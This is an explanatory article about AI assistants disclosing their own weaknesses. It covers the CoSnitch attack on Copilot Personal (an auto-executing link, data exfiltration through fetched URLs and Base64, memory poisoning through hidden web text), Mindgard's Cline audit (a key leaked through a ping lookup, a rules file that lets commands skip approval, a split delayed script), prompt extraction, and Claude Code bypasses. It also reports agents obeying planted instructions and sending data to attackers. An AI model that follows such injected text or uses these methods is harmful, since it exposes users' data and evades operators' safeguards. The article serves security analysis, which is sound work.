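# Talking AI coding assistants into revealing their own security weaknesses, and how that differs from a breach

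## What does it mean to talk an assistant into revealing its weaknesses?

AI coding assistants, such as OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot, use a language model to read, write or run code for a developer. The developer and the assistant communicate in ordinary language, so the developer can also ask about the assistant itself, including which instructions it works under, which tools it has, and what it will refuse to do and why. Users and security researchers have asked such questions of assistants already on the market, and some of the replies have described hidden instructions or weaknesses in the product.

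Self-disclosure refers to an assistant's statements about its own instructions, tools, design or weaknesses. It may follow from a plain question that the operator (the company that runs the product) is happy to have answered, or from prompt manipulation, the use of ordinary input to obtain output or behaviour that the operator did not intend. *CoSnitch* (Varonis, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which researchers at the data-security firm questioned Microsoft Copilot Personal about its safeguards until a reply pointed them to a flaw. The firm calls this method meta-hacking. Copilot Personal is a consumer assistant, not a coding tool.

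How much such a reply matters depends largely on which part of the product it concerns.

### The layers of a coding assistant

Codex is a convenient example because OpenAI publishes the code of its command-line version, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by a member of OpenAI's technical staff, explains how a request travels through it.

The model at the centre of the assistant takes in text, which the software first converts into numbered units called tokens, and produces more text. It can open a file or reach a network only by writing a request for other software to do so.

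That other software is the product code around the model, which engineers call the harness. The harness assembles the model's input, carries out the model's requests and shows the result to the developer. The input, or prompt, is a list of items, each with a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. In Codex, the list starts with a system message, whose content OpenAI's server controls, along with tool definitions and instructions, which the program on the developer's machine supplies. The rest of the list is a message about permissions, any standing instructions from the developer, a note of the current folder and the developer's request, in that order.

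The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions, which come before the user's messages and which the user usually does not see. But Bolin points out that Codex's instructions for each model are in its public code repository, where anyone can read them. A user who coaxed that text out of Codex in conversation would learn nothing new, though this does not apply to the server's own system message.

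Each tool definition lists the tool's name, a description and the parameters it accepts. Codex has a planning tool, web search and a shell tool that runs commands on the developer's machine. Developers can add more, usually through MCP servers, which are programs that provide tools to a model over a shared protocol.

The outermost layer is whatever the tools can reach: source files, configuration files, and accounts on other services. A sandbox restricts file access and network use, but only for the shell tool. Tools from MCP servers run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

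### One question, followed through

In a hypothetical exchange, a developer opens an AI coding assistant in a project folder and asks why the login test fails. Out of curiosity, the developer also asks whether the assistant could delete files outside the folder.

The harness adds the message to the end of the prompt and sends everything to the model. Nothing in the prompt explains the failing test, so the model outputs a tool call with a command to print the test file. The harness runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and sends it all again. The model may request more files in the same way. Eventually it produces an ordinary message saying that the test expects an error text that somebody has since reworded, and that the assistant can't write outside the project folder.

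The model based its answer about the test on the actual file. It answered the question about deletion without a tool call, by restating a list of writable folders from a permissions message already in the prompt. The developer now knows what that message contains, but not whether the sandbox really blocks deletions, which they could check by trying to delete a worthless file. The model would probably have given the same reply if the sandbox had been broken. And if the developer had earlier connected a file-management tool through an MCP server, the reply might be true of the shell but not of the product as a whole.

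### What an assistant can give away

The instructions and the tool list are the easiest things to obtain, because they are in the prompt on every request and the model can copy them. Getting an assistant to do so is called prompt extraction. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that operators can regard prompts as commercial secrets and that a prompt may also be relevant to security. It cites research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. Codex's vendor, by contrast, publishes most of its prompt text.

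Facts about the product's design are harder to obtain. They include how a web page treats a link, which checks run before a command, and which feature the engineers switched off last year. These facts are in the product code, which the model knows about only if a description of it appears in the prompt, the training data or something a tool retrieves. A reply about design can therefore be right, out of date, or a confabulation (a fluent statement with no basis in fact). Copilot Personal's reply about an undocumented link parameter was a reply about design, and Varonis found that it was useful by building the link and watching it work.

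An assistant can also reveal real secrets, such as passwords, access keys, customer records or unreleased source code, if a tool fetches them or somebody pastes them in. NIST lists the exposure of private information in the prompt separately from theft of the system prompt. It gives the example of an assistant set up to summarise a database in general terms, where a user can sometimes get individual rows just by asking. The output still needs checking, because NIST reports that certain models revealed details such as email addresses at rates above 8%, but that their replies could name the wrong owner.

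The groups can overlap. If an operator writes an access key into the system prompt, anyone who extracts the prompt also steals the key. The harm also depends on who receives the answer. A coding assistant that prints a developer's own key on that developer's screen has disclosed it to nobody new, but sending the same key to a stranger is a serious loss.

### Who is speaking and who is harmed

The usual terms for these attacks differ mainly in where the words come from and in what the speaker wants.

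| Term | Who supplies the words | What the speaker wants | Who usually bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The person who is using the assistant | Behaviour that the operator's instructions rule out | The operator, and anyone whose data the system holds |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider, through a file, web page or message that the assistant reads | Influence over an assistant that is working for someone else | The user |
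| Prompt extraction | Usually the person who is using the assistant | The text of the system prompt or the tool descriptions | The operator |
| Jailbreaking | The person who is using the assistant | Content that the developer trained the model to refuse | The vendor's reputation, or third parties if the content helps someone to hurt them |

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, modeling it on SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a form field and a poorly written program pastes them into its own command and runs them. Language models have a similar flaw. NIST traces many of the weaknesses in language model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. In the invented exchange above, the operator's rules, the developer's question and the contents of the test file all reached the model in one sequence of tokens.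 The role labels mark which parts should take priority, but they do not keep the parts separate.

Text that a chatbot retrieves can change its behavior even without an attacker. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a collection of his posts, describes a demonstration chatbot that somebody built on the documentation of one of his programs. When asked about the meaning of life, it answered as a witty gerbil because the search step had retrieved release notes containing a sample prompt that told a model to pretend to be one. A coding assistant that reads the documentation of a downloaded library runs the same risk, and an outsider who writes that documentation can include harmful instructions.

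The terms overlap: someone can use direct injection, which is a method, to achieve prompt extraction, which is a goal. Authorities disagree about how to classify jailbreaking. Willison insists that it differs from injection, because injection requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the model's own safety training. NIST classifies both as "direct prompting attacks" when the user is the attacker. According to the security vendor Pillar Security, two widely used threat catalogues, OWASP's list for language models and MITRE ATLAS, treat jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

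Willison has a practical reason for distinguishing jailbreaking from prompt injection. A company may buy a filter trained on jailbreaks and find that it blocks requests for napalm recipes but lets through an email that tells an assistant to forward the latest sales figures to a stranger. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison complains that developers who confuse the two also tend to dismiss injection as someone else's problem. He concedes that the distinction is less clear in real products, because many chat applications keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can override them.

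Questioning an assistant about its safeguards doesn't fit any of these terms neatly. The questions come from the user, so the conversation is on the direct side. But asking why a certain action is impossible doesn't override any instruction, and the developer may never have trained the model to refuse to answer. Support staff get questions like that every day. Such a question becomes prompt manipulation when the user asks it to get something that the operator did not intend to release. Any harm tends to come later and affect someone else. In the Copilot Personal case, other users were at risk because they might click on a link that an attacker had built from the answer.

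### The comparison with social engineering

Security people use the term *social engineering* for getting information by talking. NIST's glossary collects several definitions of it, and in all of them the target is a person. One describes winning an individual's confidence to deceive them into revealing sensitive information, obtaining unauthorized access or committing fraud. The standard example is a caller who claims to be from the IT department and asks an employee for a password.

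Varonis extends the term to models and describes meta-hacking as "social engineering the reasoning engine itself". The United Nations University article *The AI That Ratted Itself Out* compares it to a burglar asking a homeowner why nobody could get past the alarm. The homeowner, meaning to reassure, explains how the alarm works. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* also uses the comparison to social engineering, but for a third party who plants text to mislead an assistant while it is serving the user, much as a phishing email misleads its reader. In meta-hacking, the user does the persuading.

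The comparison describes the attacker's method well in both situations. The attacker breaks no code and relies on plausible language and a target whose job is to help. The attacker can also build up gradually, much as a good confidence trickster does. NIST describes an attack named Crescendo, which opens with harmless-looking messages and works up over several turns to content that the model would have refused at the outset. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks have come to look more like social engineering than like blunt orders to override earlier instructions. In a statement that Fortune (2025) quotes, OpenAI extends the comparison to defence, saying that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

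The Decoder called that last comparison misleading, and there are good reasons to be cautious about it. An office worker who opens a letter full of orders can see that it did not come from the manager, but a model receives the letter and the manager's orders as the same kind of material. Willison calls language models gullible and adds that they need to stay that way, since they are useful only because they follow instructions. Training can make employees more suspicious of strangers without much harm to their work. It is much less clear how to do this for a model, whose job is to act on text.

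Unlike software, people also face social consequences if they abuse someone's trust. Willison would let a trusted friend use his logged-in browser for this reason.

Assistants also differ from people in what they remember. A help-desk clerk who has fielded two odd calls will be wary of a third. Bolin explains that Codex's requests are stateless, so it sends the whole conversation to the model each time instead of relying on the server to remember earlier requests. A new conversation should therefore begin without the refusals from the last one, and the questioner can reword and try again. However, some assistants, including Copilot Personal, store notes between sessions, and an operator that logs its traffic can spot a persistent questioner and close the account.

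The information obtained also differs in reliability. An employee who is tricked normally gives the real password. A model pressed in the same way may produce a parameter, rule or password that has never existed, and state it as confidently as a real one. Words like "confess" and "snitch" hide this difference because they suggest a witness with private knowledge of the facts.

### Three products called Copilot

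Much of the public discussion concerns "Copilot", a name that several products share. UNU separates GitHub Copilot, the only AI coding assistant among them, from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which serves work and school accounts, and from Copilot Personal, Microsoft's free chat assistant for consumers.

Each product gives its model access to different things. Copilot Personal can connect to a user's Gmail, Google Drive and calendar, and it keeps a memory across sessions. A coding assistant such as Codex works on source files and can run commands. Varonis often writes just "Copilot" and emphasizes the danger to enterprises, so readers could easily mistake its finding for one about office or programming tools. According to UNU, the flaws affected only Copilot Personal. Microsoft 365 Copilot had a separate problem, SearchLeak, which Varonis had found earlier in 2026. Neither Varonis nor UNU reports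 a test of GitHub Copilot.

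## What happened when researchers questioned Microsoft Copilot about itself?

Varonis published its account of CoSnitch on 18 August 2026, the same day that Microsoft released its fix. CoSnitch is a set of three flaws in Copilot Personal that together let an attacker take a person's email after a single click on a link. Based on the published evidence, the conversation with Copilot accounts for only one of the three flaws, although Varonis and much of the press presented the conversation and the attack as one story.

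### The conversation

A web link can carry extra values, called parameters, after the page's address. Copilot's website accepted a parameter that put text into the message box, so anyone could make a link that opened Copilot with a question already typed. The person who clicked still had to press Enter, and the researchers wanted to remove that step. RBC-Ukraine's *Copilot випадково відкрив хакерам секретну команду*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, describes their goal as an exploit that would leak data once a victim clicked the link.

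The researchers began by asking Copilot how to run a prompt without any action by the user. Copilot replied that this was impossible because a prompt needs the user's intent and does not start by itself. The researchers then asked about the structure of Copilot's links, about deep links (links that open a specific place inside an application), and about what happens when the page loads with text already in the text box. They phrased each question as a natural follow-up so it would not look like a probe.

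Each time Copilot refused, it gave a technical reason that researchers could use to form their next question. To give an invented example, if Copilot replied that a check blocks automatic sending, they could ask what the check looks for.

In one of these refusals, Copilot named a second link parameter, which Microsoft had not documented and the researchers had not asked about. It explained what the parameter had once done and listed the protections that had since disabled it. Varonis published a screenshot of Copilot explaining why automatic sending doesn't work and listing the disabled parameters.

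The researchers built a link from the description and opened it. The prompt ran at once, without a click or a keypress on the page. Copilot had correctly said that the parameter existed and what it did, but it was wrong that the parameter no longer worked. Users' safety depended on that point, so someone who read only the conversation would have seen no reason to worry.

Meta-hacking works partly through the model's refusals, whereas a jailbreak succeeds when the model stops refusing. Copilot kept insisting that what the researchers were attempting was impossible, but Varonis says it had supplied the necessary detail several exchanges before the end, "while explaining why we'd never be able to use it".

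### What the researchers built

The working link demonstrates the first flaw, automatic execution. A victim might receive the link in an email or a chat message, or scan it as a QR code. The browser opens Copilot's genuine website, where the victim is already logged in, and the second parameter submits the attacker's text. Copilot treats the text as the user's own message and acts on it with access to the victim's chat history, memory and connected apps. It carries on even if the victim closes the tab immediately.

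The second flaw let the attacker get data out. Copilot reads a user's connected accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets one service read an account on another without having the password. In one test, Copilot retrieved the full text of an email that contained a password. Copilot can also fetch and summarise web pages, and the researchers used this feature to send stolen text to a server they controlled. Their prompt told Copilot to write the text into a web address on that server, then summarise the page at that address. When Copilot requested the page, the server logged the address, including the stolen text.

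Varonis also had Copilot convert the text to Base64, an encoding that makes readable text look like gibberish, to help it past filters that search outgoing traffic for passwords. To security software, the request looked like any other that Copilot makes to fetch a page. How much an attacker could take depended on which apps the victim had connected. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* says that without connected apps, the attacker could get only what the victim had shared with Copilot in their sessions.

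The third flaw, which let an outsider change Copilot's memory, does not need the special link. The attacker publishes a web page with hidden instructions, for example in tiny white text, and waits for someone to ask Copilot to summarize it. Copilot passes all of the page's text to the model, including what a human reader can't see. The model may then follow an instruction to add a note to Copilot's permanent memory for that user, which affects every later session. In one demonstration, the researchers used such a note to make Copilot present a known software vulnerability as harmless.

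Varonis writes that the note persists "forever", but also that the user can delete it in the memory settings. Changing a password does not remove the note, because it is not tied to the login. Varonis says most users never open the memory settings, and Copilot's summary looks normal, so a victim would have little reason to check.

Varonis's list of steps for meta-hacking runs from the first question to automatic execution. For the other two flaws, Varonis describes tests but shows no exchange in which Copilot suggested either of them. It still writes that Copilot "surfaced its own vulnerabilities", in the plural, and UNU says Copilot handed over the exact steps to bypass its own defences. The researchers would not have needed Copilot's help with the other two, because fetching web pages was an ordinary feature of the product and, as TechRadar notes, people had observed indirect prompt injection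 before. The questioning may have helped there too, but Varonis offers no evidence that it did.

### Microsoft's record of the flaw

Microsoft lists the flaw as CVE-2026-24301. CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so vendors and defenders can be sure they mean the same one. The entry's title is "Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", and the affected product is "Copilot Web".

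Microsoft classifies the flaw as command injection (CWE-77), in which a program builds a command partly from outside input and fails to neutralise the elements that change what the command does. OpenCVE (2026), a site that tracks the catalogue, reproduces Microsoft's one-sentence description, which adds only that an unauthorized attacker could disclose information over a network.

Command injection fits the first flaw reasonably well, since Copilot carried out text from a link as an instruction. But Microsoft does not specify which of Varonis's three flaws the entry covers, and the entry contains nothing about link parameters, memory or a conversation.

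The flaw scores 8.8 out of 10 for severity under CVSS, a standard formula that combines eight ratings. CVSS calls that "high" because "critical" starts at 9.0, but Microsoft rates the flaw "critical" on its own scale. Press reports use both words.

| Component | Microsoft's rating | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The attacker can work over the internet |
| Attack complexity | Low | The attack needs no unusual conditions |
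| Privileges required | None | The attacker needs no prior access to the system |
| User interaction | Required | A victim has to do something, such as click a link |
| Scope | Unchanged | The damage stays under the same security authority as the flawed component |
| Confidentiality | High | The attacker can read highly sensitive data |
| Integrity | High | The attacker can make serious changes to data |
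| Availability | High | The attacker can deny people the use of the service |

The score is below the critical range because the attack requires the victim to click. If it required no action by the victim, the same formula would give 9.8.

The availability rating is harder to understand. Varonis describes no way to shut Copilot down or lock anyone out of it, and Microsoft's own title mentions only disclosure. With availability set to "none", the score would be 8.1, and with confidentiality as the only loss, it would be 6.5. The score could also arguably be higher, because the researchers took mail from Gmail, which Google runs, and rating the scope as "changed" would bring it to 9.6. The 8.8 is therefore a rough guide to the flaw's severity and depends on some debatable choices. OpenCVE's history shows a similar inconsistency in a separate assessment, where the rating for technical impact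 went from partial to total on 27 August and back to partial the next day.

Microsoft also gives a "temporal" score of 7.7, which adjusts the first score for circumstances that can change. It is lower because an official fix exists and Microsoft rates the availability of attack code as "unproven". The third factor is confidence in the report, which Microsoft marks as "confirmed". This is the most useful rating for judging Varonis's account because it means Microsoft accepts that the flaw was real.

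### Eight months to a fix

Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it about eight months later, on 18 August 2026. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the company could apply the fix for everyone at once. According to Microsoft's record, users don't need to do anything.

Little is public about the months in between. OpenCVE shows that Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 21 January 2026, but vendors often reserve numbers in advance, so the date doesn't establish when Microsoft confirmed the flaw. A post by Fame Systems (2026) mentions a quiet partial fix in February. *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data* (Kantra, 2026) refers to a "final fix" in August, which would be consistent with an earlier partial one. But neither Microsoft's record nor Varonis's post mentions the February fix, and it remains unconfirmed.

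It is also unclear how Microsoft fixed the problem. TechRadar speculates that Microsoft may have instructed Copilot to stop explaining how its guardrails work. That alone would be a poor fix, because the link would still work for anyone who already knew the parameter. TechRadar also says the problem was "not a bug in the code", which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft classifying it as command injection.

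Nobody has reported a real attack. Varonis has seen no evidence of one, Microsoft lists the flaw as not exploited, and OpenCVE shows that it isn't on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. But Varonis also argues that the outgoing requests look like normal traffic and that a change to Copilot's memory leaves no log entry that security tools would flag. If so, a victim's employer or an outside firm would probably have missed an attack. Microsoft, which runs the servers, was in a better position to look, but its record doesn't describe what the company checked.

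### How far the account can be trusted

Varonis sells data-security software, and its post ends by offering a product demonstration and a free risk assessment. Fame Systems also points out this commercial interest, which probably explains some of the post's emphasis on enterprises. Varonis claims that meta-hacking works on any agentic platform (roughly, any assistant that can take actions through tools) that people address in ordinary language, but the post gives evidence from only one product. However, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw exists and credits Lior Adar of Varonis as a finder.

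Microsoft also credits two other finders, Spandan Pokhrel and Anshuman Goel, who works at Microsoft. The record has no details of what each of them found or how, and Varonis doesn't mention them. One of them may have found the same parameter by ordinary means, such as reading the code that the website sends to the browser. If so, the conversation with Copilot was only one way to find the flaw, and perhaps not the easiest.

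No one outside Varonis has confirmed the conversation itself. Microsoft's record doesn't mention it, and the press coverage largely retells Varonis's post. For example, PC Gamer's *Copilot was bamboozled into revealing how to hack itself, security researchers claim* credits The Register for the story and takes its quotations from the post. The post contains screenshots but no full transcript, so readers can't count the attempts or see how strongly the questions hinted at the answer.

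A transcript would also show how many false leads there were. The screenshot's caption refers to disabled parameters in the plural, but Varonis reports testing only one undocumented parameter. The researchers may have tried the others and found that they really were disabled or that Copilot had made them up. Either result would make meta-hacking look less efficient than it does in the published account. Varonis also doesn't explain where Copilot got its information about the parameter, so it is hard to tell whether other assistants would reveal something similar.

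Varonis is inconsistent about how casual the questioning was. In the introduction to its post, Varonis says Copilot exposed the weakness "during normal use", and Alger (2026) repeats this as "regular use" in *Copilot Exposed Its Own Vulnerabilities When Prompted*. Later in the post, the researchers write that they "deliberately kept pushing". The second description fits the steps much better, because an ordinary user would have little reason to ask a chat assistant five different ways why a link can't press Enter.

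The researchers also had experience with this kind of attack. According to HackingPassion (2026), Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025 and Microsoft fixed it on 13 January 2026. Reprompt used a link to make the consumer Copilot send out personal data, and got past its safeguards by telling it to do everything twice. SearchLeak chained three bugs in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search so that one click could expose emails, calendar entries and files. The Next Web reports that Microsoft assigned it CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026. So when Varonis's researchers reported CoSnitch, they already knew that links into Copilot were a promising place to look. A questioner without that background might not have recognised the parameter as important.

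It is difficult to know how much the undocumented parameter added to what Varonis could already do. According to the CoSnitch post, the ordinary parameter only fills in the message box, and a prompt runs automatically only with the undocumented one. But in Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), the Varonis researcher Dolev Taler explains that in the earlier attack, Reprompt, the malicious task ran immediately after the click. Microsoft fixed Reprompt in January, after Varonis had already reported CoSnitch. The CoSnitch post does not explain the difference. Microsoft may have changed how links behaved before it finished fixing Reprompt, or the two attacks may have started their prompts in different ways.

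### Reports that named the wrong product

Varonis calls the product Copilot Personal, and Microsoft calls it Copilot Web. Kantra also describes it correctly, but several other reports name a different product.

RBC-Ukraine and Fame Systems both name Microsoft 365 Copilot. Fame Systems also cites 30 million paying Copilot customers to suggest how far the flaw might reach, but that figure is little help in estimating the reach of a flaw in a free product. A company that relied on these reports might investigate its use of Microsoft 365 Copilot and overlook employees who had connected a work account to the consumer version.

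The attack used the victim's Copilot session and connected online accounts, and Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. Privacy Guides' *Windows Copilot Hacks Itself to Steal Your Data in a Single Click* calls the product "Windows Copilot" and instead describes the attack as using Copilot's access to the victim's computer. It also advises readers to update Windows, which would have had no effect on the fix.

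The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the case in its public monitor of AI incidents as *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). The entry's summary, which is labelled "AI generated", names both Copilot Personal and "365 Copilot". The entry classifies the case as an incident rather than a hazard, on the grounds that the demonstration indicated "realized harm or at least a direct pathway to harm". The only data theft on record is the one Varonis carried out in its own tests.

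## Which coding assistants have given away their own workings?

Researchers have obtained the instructions of several coding assistants by asking for them, and have used assistants to look for flaws in the products built around them. It is often harder to tell how much the conversation contributed to a finding than in the CoSnitch case, because a researcher can inspect the product as well as question the assistant. A coding assistant usually runs partly on the developer's own computer, and its source code may be public.

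### Instructions that leaked

The earliest well-known case is GitHub Copilot Chat. In May 2023, before its general release, Marvin von Hagen told it that he was an OpenAI developer working on its configuration and asked to see its rules, which it printed. A Chinese-language post by V (2023), *Github Copilot Chat的规则泄露,详细分析这31条规则*, counts 31 rules, including one about the assistant's name and one requiring it to refuse to discuss its rules. Another text that circulated as Copilot Chat's instructions, *Microsoft GitHub Copilot Chat's confidential system prompt*, describes the rules as "confidential and permanent".

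None of these accounts describes an attack that used the rules. Willison (2023), in *GitHub Copilot Chat leaked prompt*, advised companies not to bother preventing such leaks, because trying only makes the eventual leak more embarrassing.

The leak is now mainly of historical interest because Microsoft published the code of the Copilot Chat extension on 30 June 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone read and reuse it. VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025) announced the release and invited developers to look at the system prompts and at what the extension sends to the model. Willison (2025) searched the code for the prompts the same day, in *microsoft/vscode-copilot-chat*. In November 2025, the team also published the code that suggests text as a developer types, according to Microsoft's *VS Code Blog*.

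Manus, a general-purpose agent from the Chinese startup Monica, revealed details of its own workings in March 2025. It writes and runs code on a Linux machine in the cloud, though it is not a dedicated coding assistant. The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025) reports that an X user called Jian asked Manus for the code that runs its sandbox. Jian found that the agent appeared to use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 29 tools and an open-source program called Browser Use. Until then, Monica had said only that Manus ran on "several distinct models".

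Manus's chief scientist, Yichao "Peak" Ji, confirmed the basic architecture and said it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several modified versions of Qwen, a Chinese model family. He played down the disclosure, saying that the sandbox code was only lightly obfuscated and only received commands from the agents.

Ji also warned that prompts people obtain by jailbreaking Manus are usually hallucinated, because users talk only to an "executor" agent, which cannot see the details of the agents that plan the work or supply background knowledge.

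The collection of Manus material that jlia0 posted on GitHub fits Ji's description quite well. It lists 29 tools, and its instructions describe the planner only as a source of messages to the executor. But the collection also contains a beginner's guide to writing prompts and a self-description that lists sharing system prompts among the things Manus cannot do. The model may have written these pages when somebody asked it about itself. Ji's confirmation of the architecture doesn't establish that every page is genuine.

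### Mindgard's audit of Cline

In both of those cases, the assistant revealed only its instructions. Mindgard, an AI security firm, makes a stronger claim about Cline, an open-source coding assistant that works inside editors such as VS Code. Mindgard began an audit on 22 August 2025 and had found four issues by 24 August. Its paper *From Prompt to Pwn* explains that the work started with obtaining Cline's system prompt, and argues that knowing it helped the firm find and exploit the flaws.

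Cline's prompt was not secret, because its public GitHub repository contains the prompts, the tool definitions and the code that decides whether a command may run. Mindgard does not say whether it also got the text by talking to Cline. Its quotation from the prompt includes a blacked-out folder name, which suggests that the text came from a running copy of the product, but anyone could have read nearly the same words on GitHub. Hackread's *Cline Bot AI Agent Vulnerable to Data Theft and Code Execution* calls the prompt "secret instructions", which is misleading for Cline.

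The prompt matters because it affects which commands Cline runs without the user's approval. With each command, the model must set a flag for whether the user has to approve it first. The prompt instructs the model to require approval for actions such as deleting files, installing software or using the network, and to waive it for safe ones such as reading files. With the settings that Mindgard tested, which it describes as the default, Cline ran a command without user approval if the model had marked it as safe. Much of the developer's protection therefore depended on the model's judgement, which text in a project file could influence.

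Three of the four issues are indirect prompt injections that exploit this arrangement. The attacker prepares a project folder, which the developer opens and asks Cline to analyse. Mindgard tested the attacks on OpenAI's gpt-4o and on Sonic, a free model whose maker Cline had not yet named.

| Issue | What it required | What Cline did | Result on 31 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a secret key | Instructions in a code comment, a key stored in the project, and an internet domain under the attacker's control | Read the key and sent it out inside a network lookup, without asking | Cline pointed out the injection and did not obey |
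| Commands without approval | A file of instructions in the folder that Cline reads for project rules | Ran a risky download without asking | Cline identified the command as malicious and did not run it |
| Delayed script | Instructions in two files, which Cline had to read in the right order before a timer ran out | Altered a harmless script while an earlier command was waiting to run it | Cline did not follow the instructions |
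| Name of the model | An error at the company supplying the model | Displayed a message that named the model behind Sonic as xAI's grok-4 | Cline had already made the name public |

The theft of the key used `ping`, a command that checks whether another computer is reachable. The injected text told Cline to ping an address on the attacker's domain that included the key. The command failed because the address didn't exist, but to look it up, the developer's computer had to query the server responsible for that domain, and the server's log would then contain the key.

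Mindgard tested Cline with and without the attacker's project rules file. Without the file, Cline flagged a command to download and run a program as dangerous and asked for approval. With the file in place, it ran the same command immediately. Putting the command itself in the rules file triggered a safety refusal, but putting it in another file and referring to that file from the rules worked. Cline commented afterwards that the command looked malicious. Nothing harmful ran, because the address in the test held no such program.

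The delayed script exploited the fact that the model checked one command at a time. The first file added an incomplete line to a script and scheduled the script to run two minutes later. The second file completed the line before the script ran. Each change looked harmless when the model assessed it, but together they made the script start a download that the model had never assessed as part of the script.

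Mindgard's claim about the system prompt is most convincing for the project rules, because the attacker's instruction has to name the approval flag, and Mindgard says it first learned of the flag from the prompt. But an attacker could also have found the flag in the public source code, which Mindgard quotes at length.

The other three issues depended less on the prompt. Sending data out through a network lookup was already a public technique. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists a report from 11 August, eleven days before Mindgard began its audit, in which the independent researcher Johann Rehberger used it against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The delayed script required a general understanding of how Cline checks commands, but there is little sign that it depended on the prompt's wording. An error message revealed the model's name without any attacker involved.

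Researchers can also look for weaknesses by trying attacks that have worked on similar products. *Cline*, a separate report on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how Cline could leak files by displaying images from an attacker's server. Rehberger notes that Microsoft had fixed a similar problem in Copilot Chat the year before.

Mindgard also makes a more general argument against OWASP's advice that developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, reasons that the real risk lies in whatever the prompt is supposed to protect, and that attackers can infer many of the prompt's rules by watching the assistant's behaviour. Mindgard replies that this gives only an approximation, while someone who has the exact text can look for contradictions and vague terms, such as an instruction in Cline's prompt to refuse requests that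 show "clear intent" to do something forbidden.

Cline is a good example for Mindgard because its prompt helped determine which commands ran without approval. But the audit does not measure how much knowing the prompt helped. That would require a second team of similar skill to work without the prompt, to see whether it needed more than two days. Hackread mistakenly credits Mindgard's researchers with OWASP's statement that disclosure is not the real risk, which they had quoted in order to disagree with it.

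Mindgard reported the issues to Cline on 27 August 2025 and got no reply to three emails it sent in September and October. On 28 October it asked on LinkedIn for a contact, and the next day Cline's vice-president of engineering wrote back. He acknowledged the issues and said Cline had dealt with the leak of the model's name. He promised better documentation for the injection flaws but did not confirm any change to the software to fix them.

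Two days later, Mindgard found that its attacks no longer worked on version 3.35.0. It did not investigate why, and it warns that variations might still work. Cline's developers may have changed the product, or a newer model may have rejected instructions that an older one followed. In the second case, the approval mechanism would still depend on the model's judgement as much as before. Cline has since admitted that it neglected another researcher's report until he made it public. That report concerned the weakness that led to the compromise of a Cline package in February 2026.

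### Assistants that helped to look for flaws

Elad Beber, a researcher at the security firm Cymulate, used Anthropic's Claude to find two flaws in Claude Code, which runs on Claude models. Cymulate's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the method inverse prompting and defines it as using a language model to analyse and reveal its own behaviour or weaknesses. Beber writes in *InversePrompt* that an assistant meant to enforce restrictions can unknowingly reveal how to bypass them, but the work he describes looks more like an ordinary code review done with an AI's help.

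Claude Code's source is not open, but its program files are on every user's computer, obfuscated to be hard to read. Beber opened them in Cursor, a different coding assistant, with Claude as the model. He asked Claude how to make the code readable, and eventually found a separate tool, WebCrack, that did this. Then he asked Claude questions about the result. Claude was reading a file Beber had given it, so it needed no inside knowledge of Claude Code, and another capable model could perhaps have done the same.

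One of the flaws let Claude Code read files outside its permitted folder. The program checked only whether a file's path began with that folder's name, so permission for a folder called "project" would also cover one called "project_private". Beber had already found this mistake in another Anthropic product, the Filesystem MCP Server, and checking Claude Code for it was his "first instinct". Claude probably helped only by making the code readable.

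Claude contributed more to the other flaw. Claude Code ran certain harmless commands without asking for approval, including one that only prints text. Beber asked Claude to write inputs that would hide a second command inside a permitted one. An early attempt failed but gave him an idea, and he kept refining the inputs until one worked. Claude then acknowledged the flaw and listed the precautions that would have prevented it. Beber calls this an open admission, but he had already seen the hidden command run.

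According to the public vulnerability catalogue's description, reproduced in Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-54795*, an attacker needs a way to put untrusted content into Claude Code's input to exploit the command flaw reliably, which limits the danger somewhat. Exploit Intel gives a severity score of 9.8, while Beber gives 8.7. Anthropic fixed the folder flaw in version 0.2.111 and the command flaw in version 1.0.20, and Beber praises its fast response.

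According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, Rehberger began his earlier work on the assistant by extracting its system prompt, as he usually does, and learned from it which tools the assistant had. During normal use, he noticed that some commands ran without approval. He then searched the program file himself for one of those commands and found the full list of commands that didn't need approval.

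At that point, because he "felt lazy", Rehberger gave Claude the list and asked it for the first time to find a way round the restrictions. Claude picked out four network commands that could carry data to an outside server. When Rehberger tested the idea, Claude refused his first, direct requests to read a file of secrets. He had to disguise the request, and then the attack worked. He reported the flaw on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic told him on 6 June that it had fixed it.

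Rehberger got an overview of the tools from the system prompt and the list from the program file. With Claude's help, he didn't have to check each entry himself. He says he often uses a model to speed up code review. Claude's help was useful, but it doesn't show that Claude had information about a weakness in Claude Code before he supplied the evidence.

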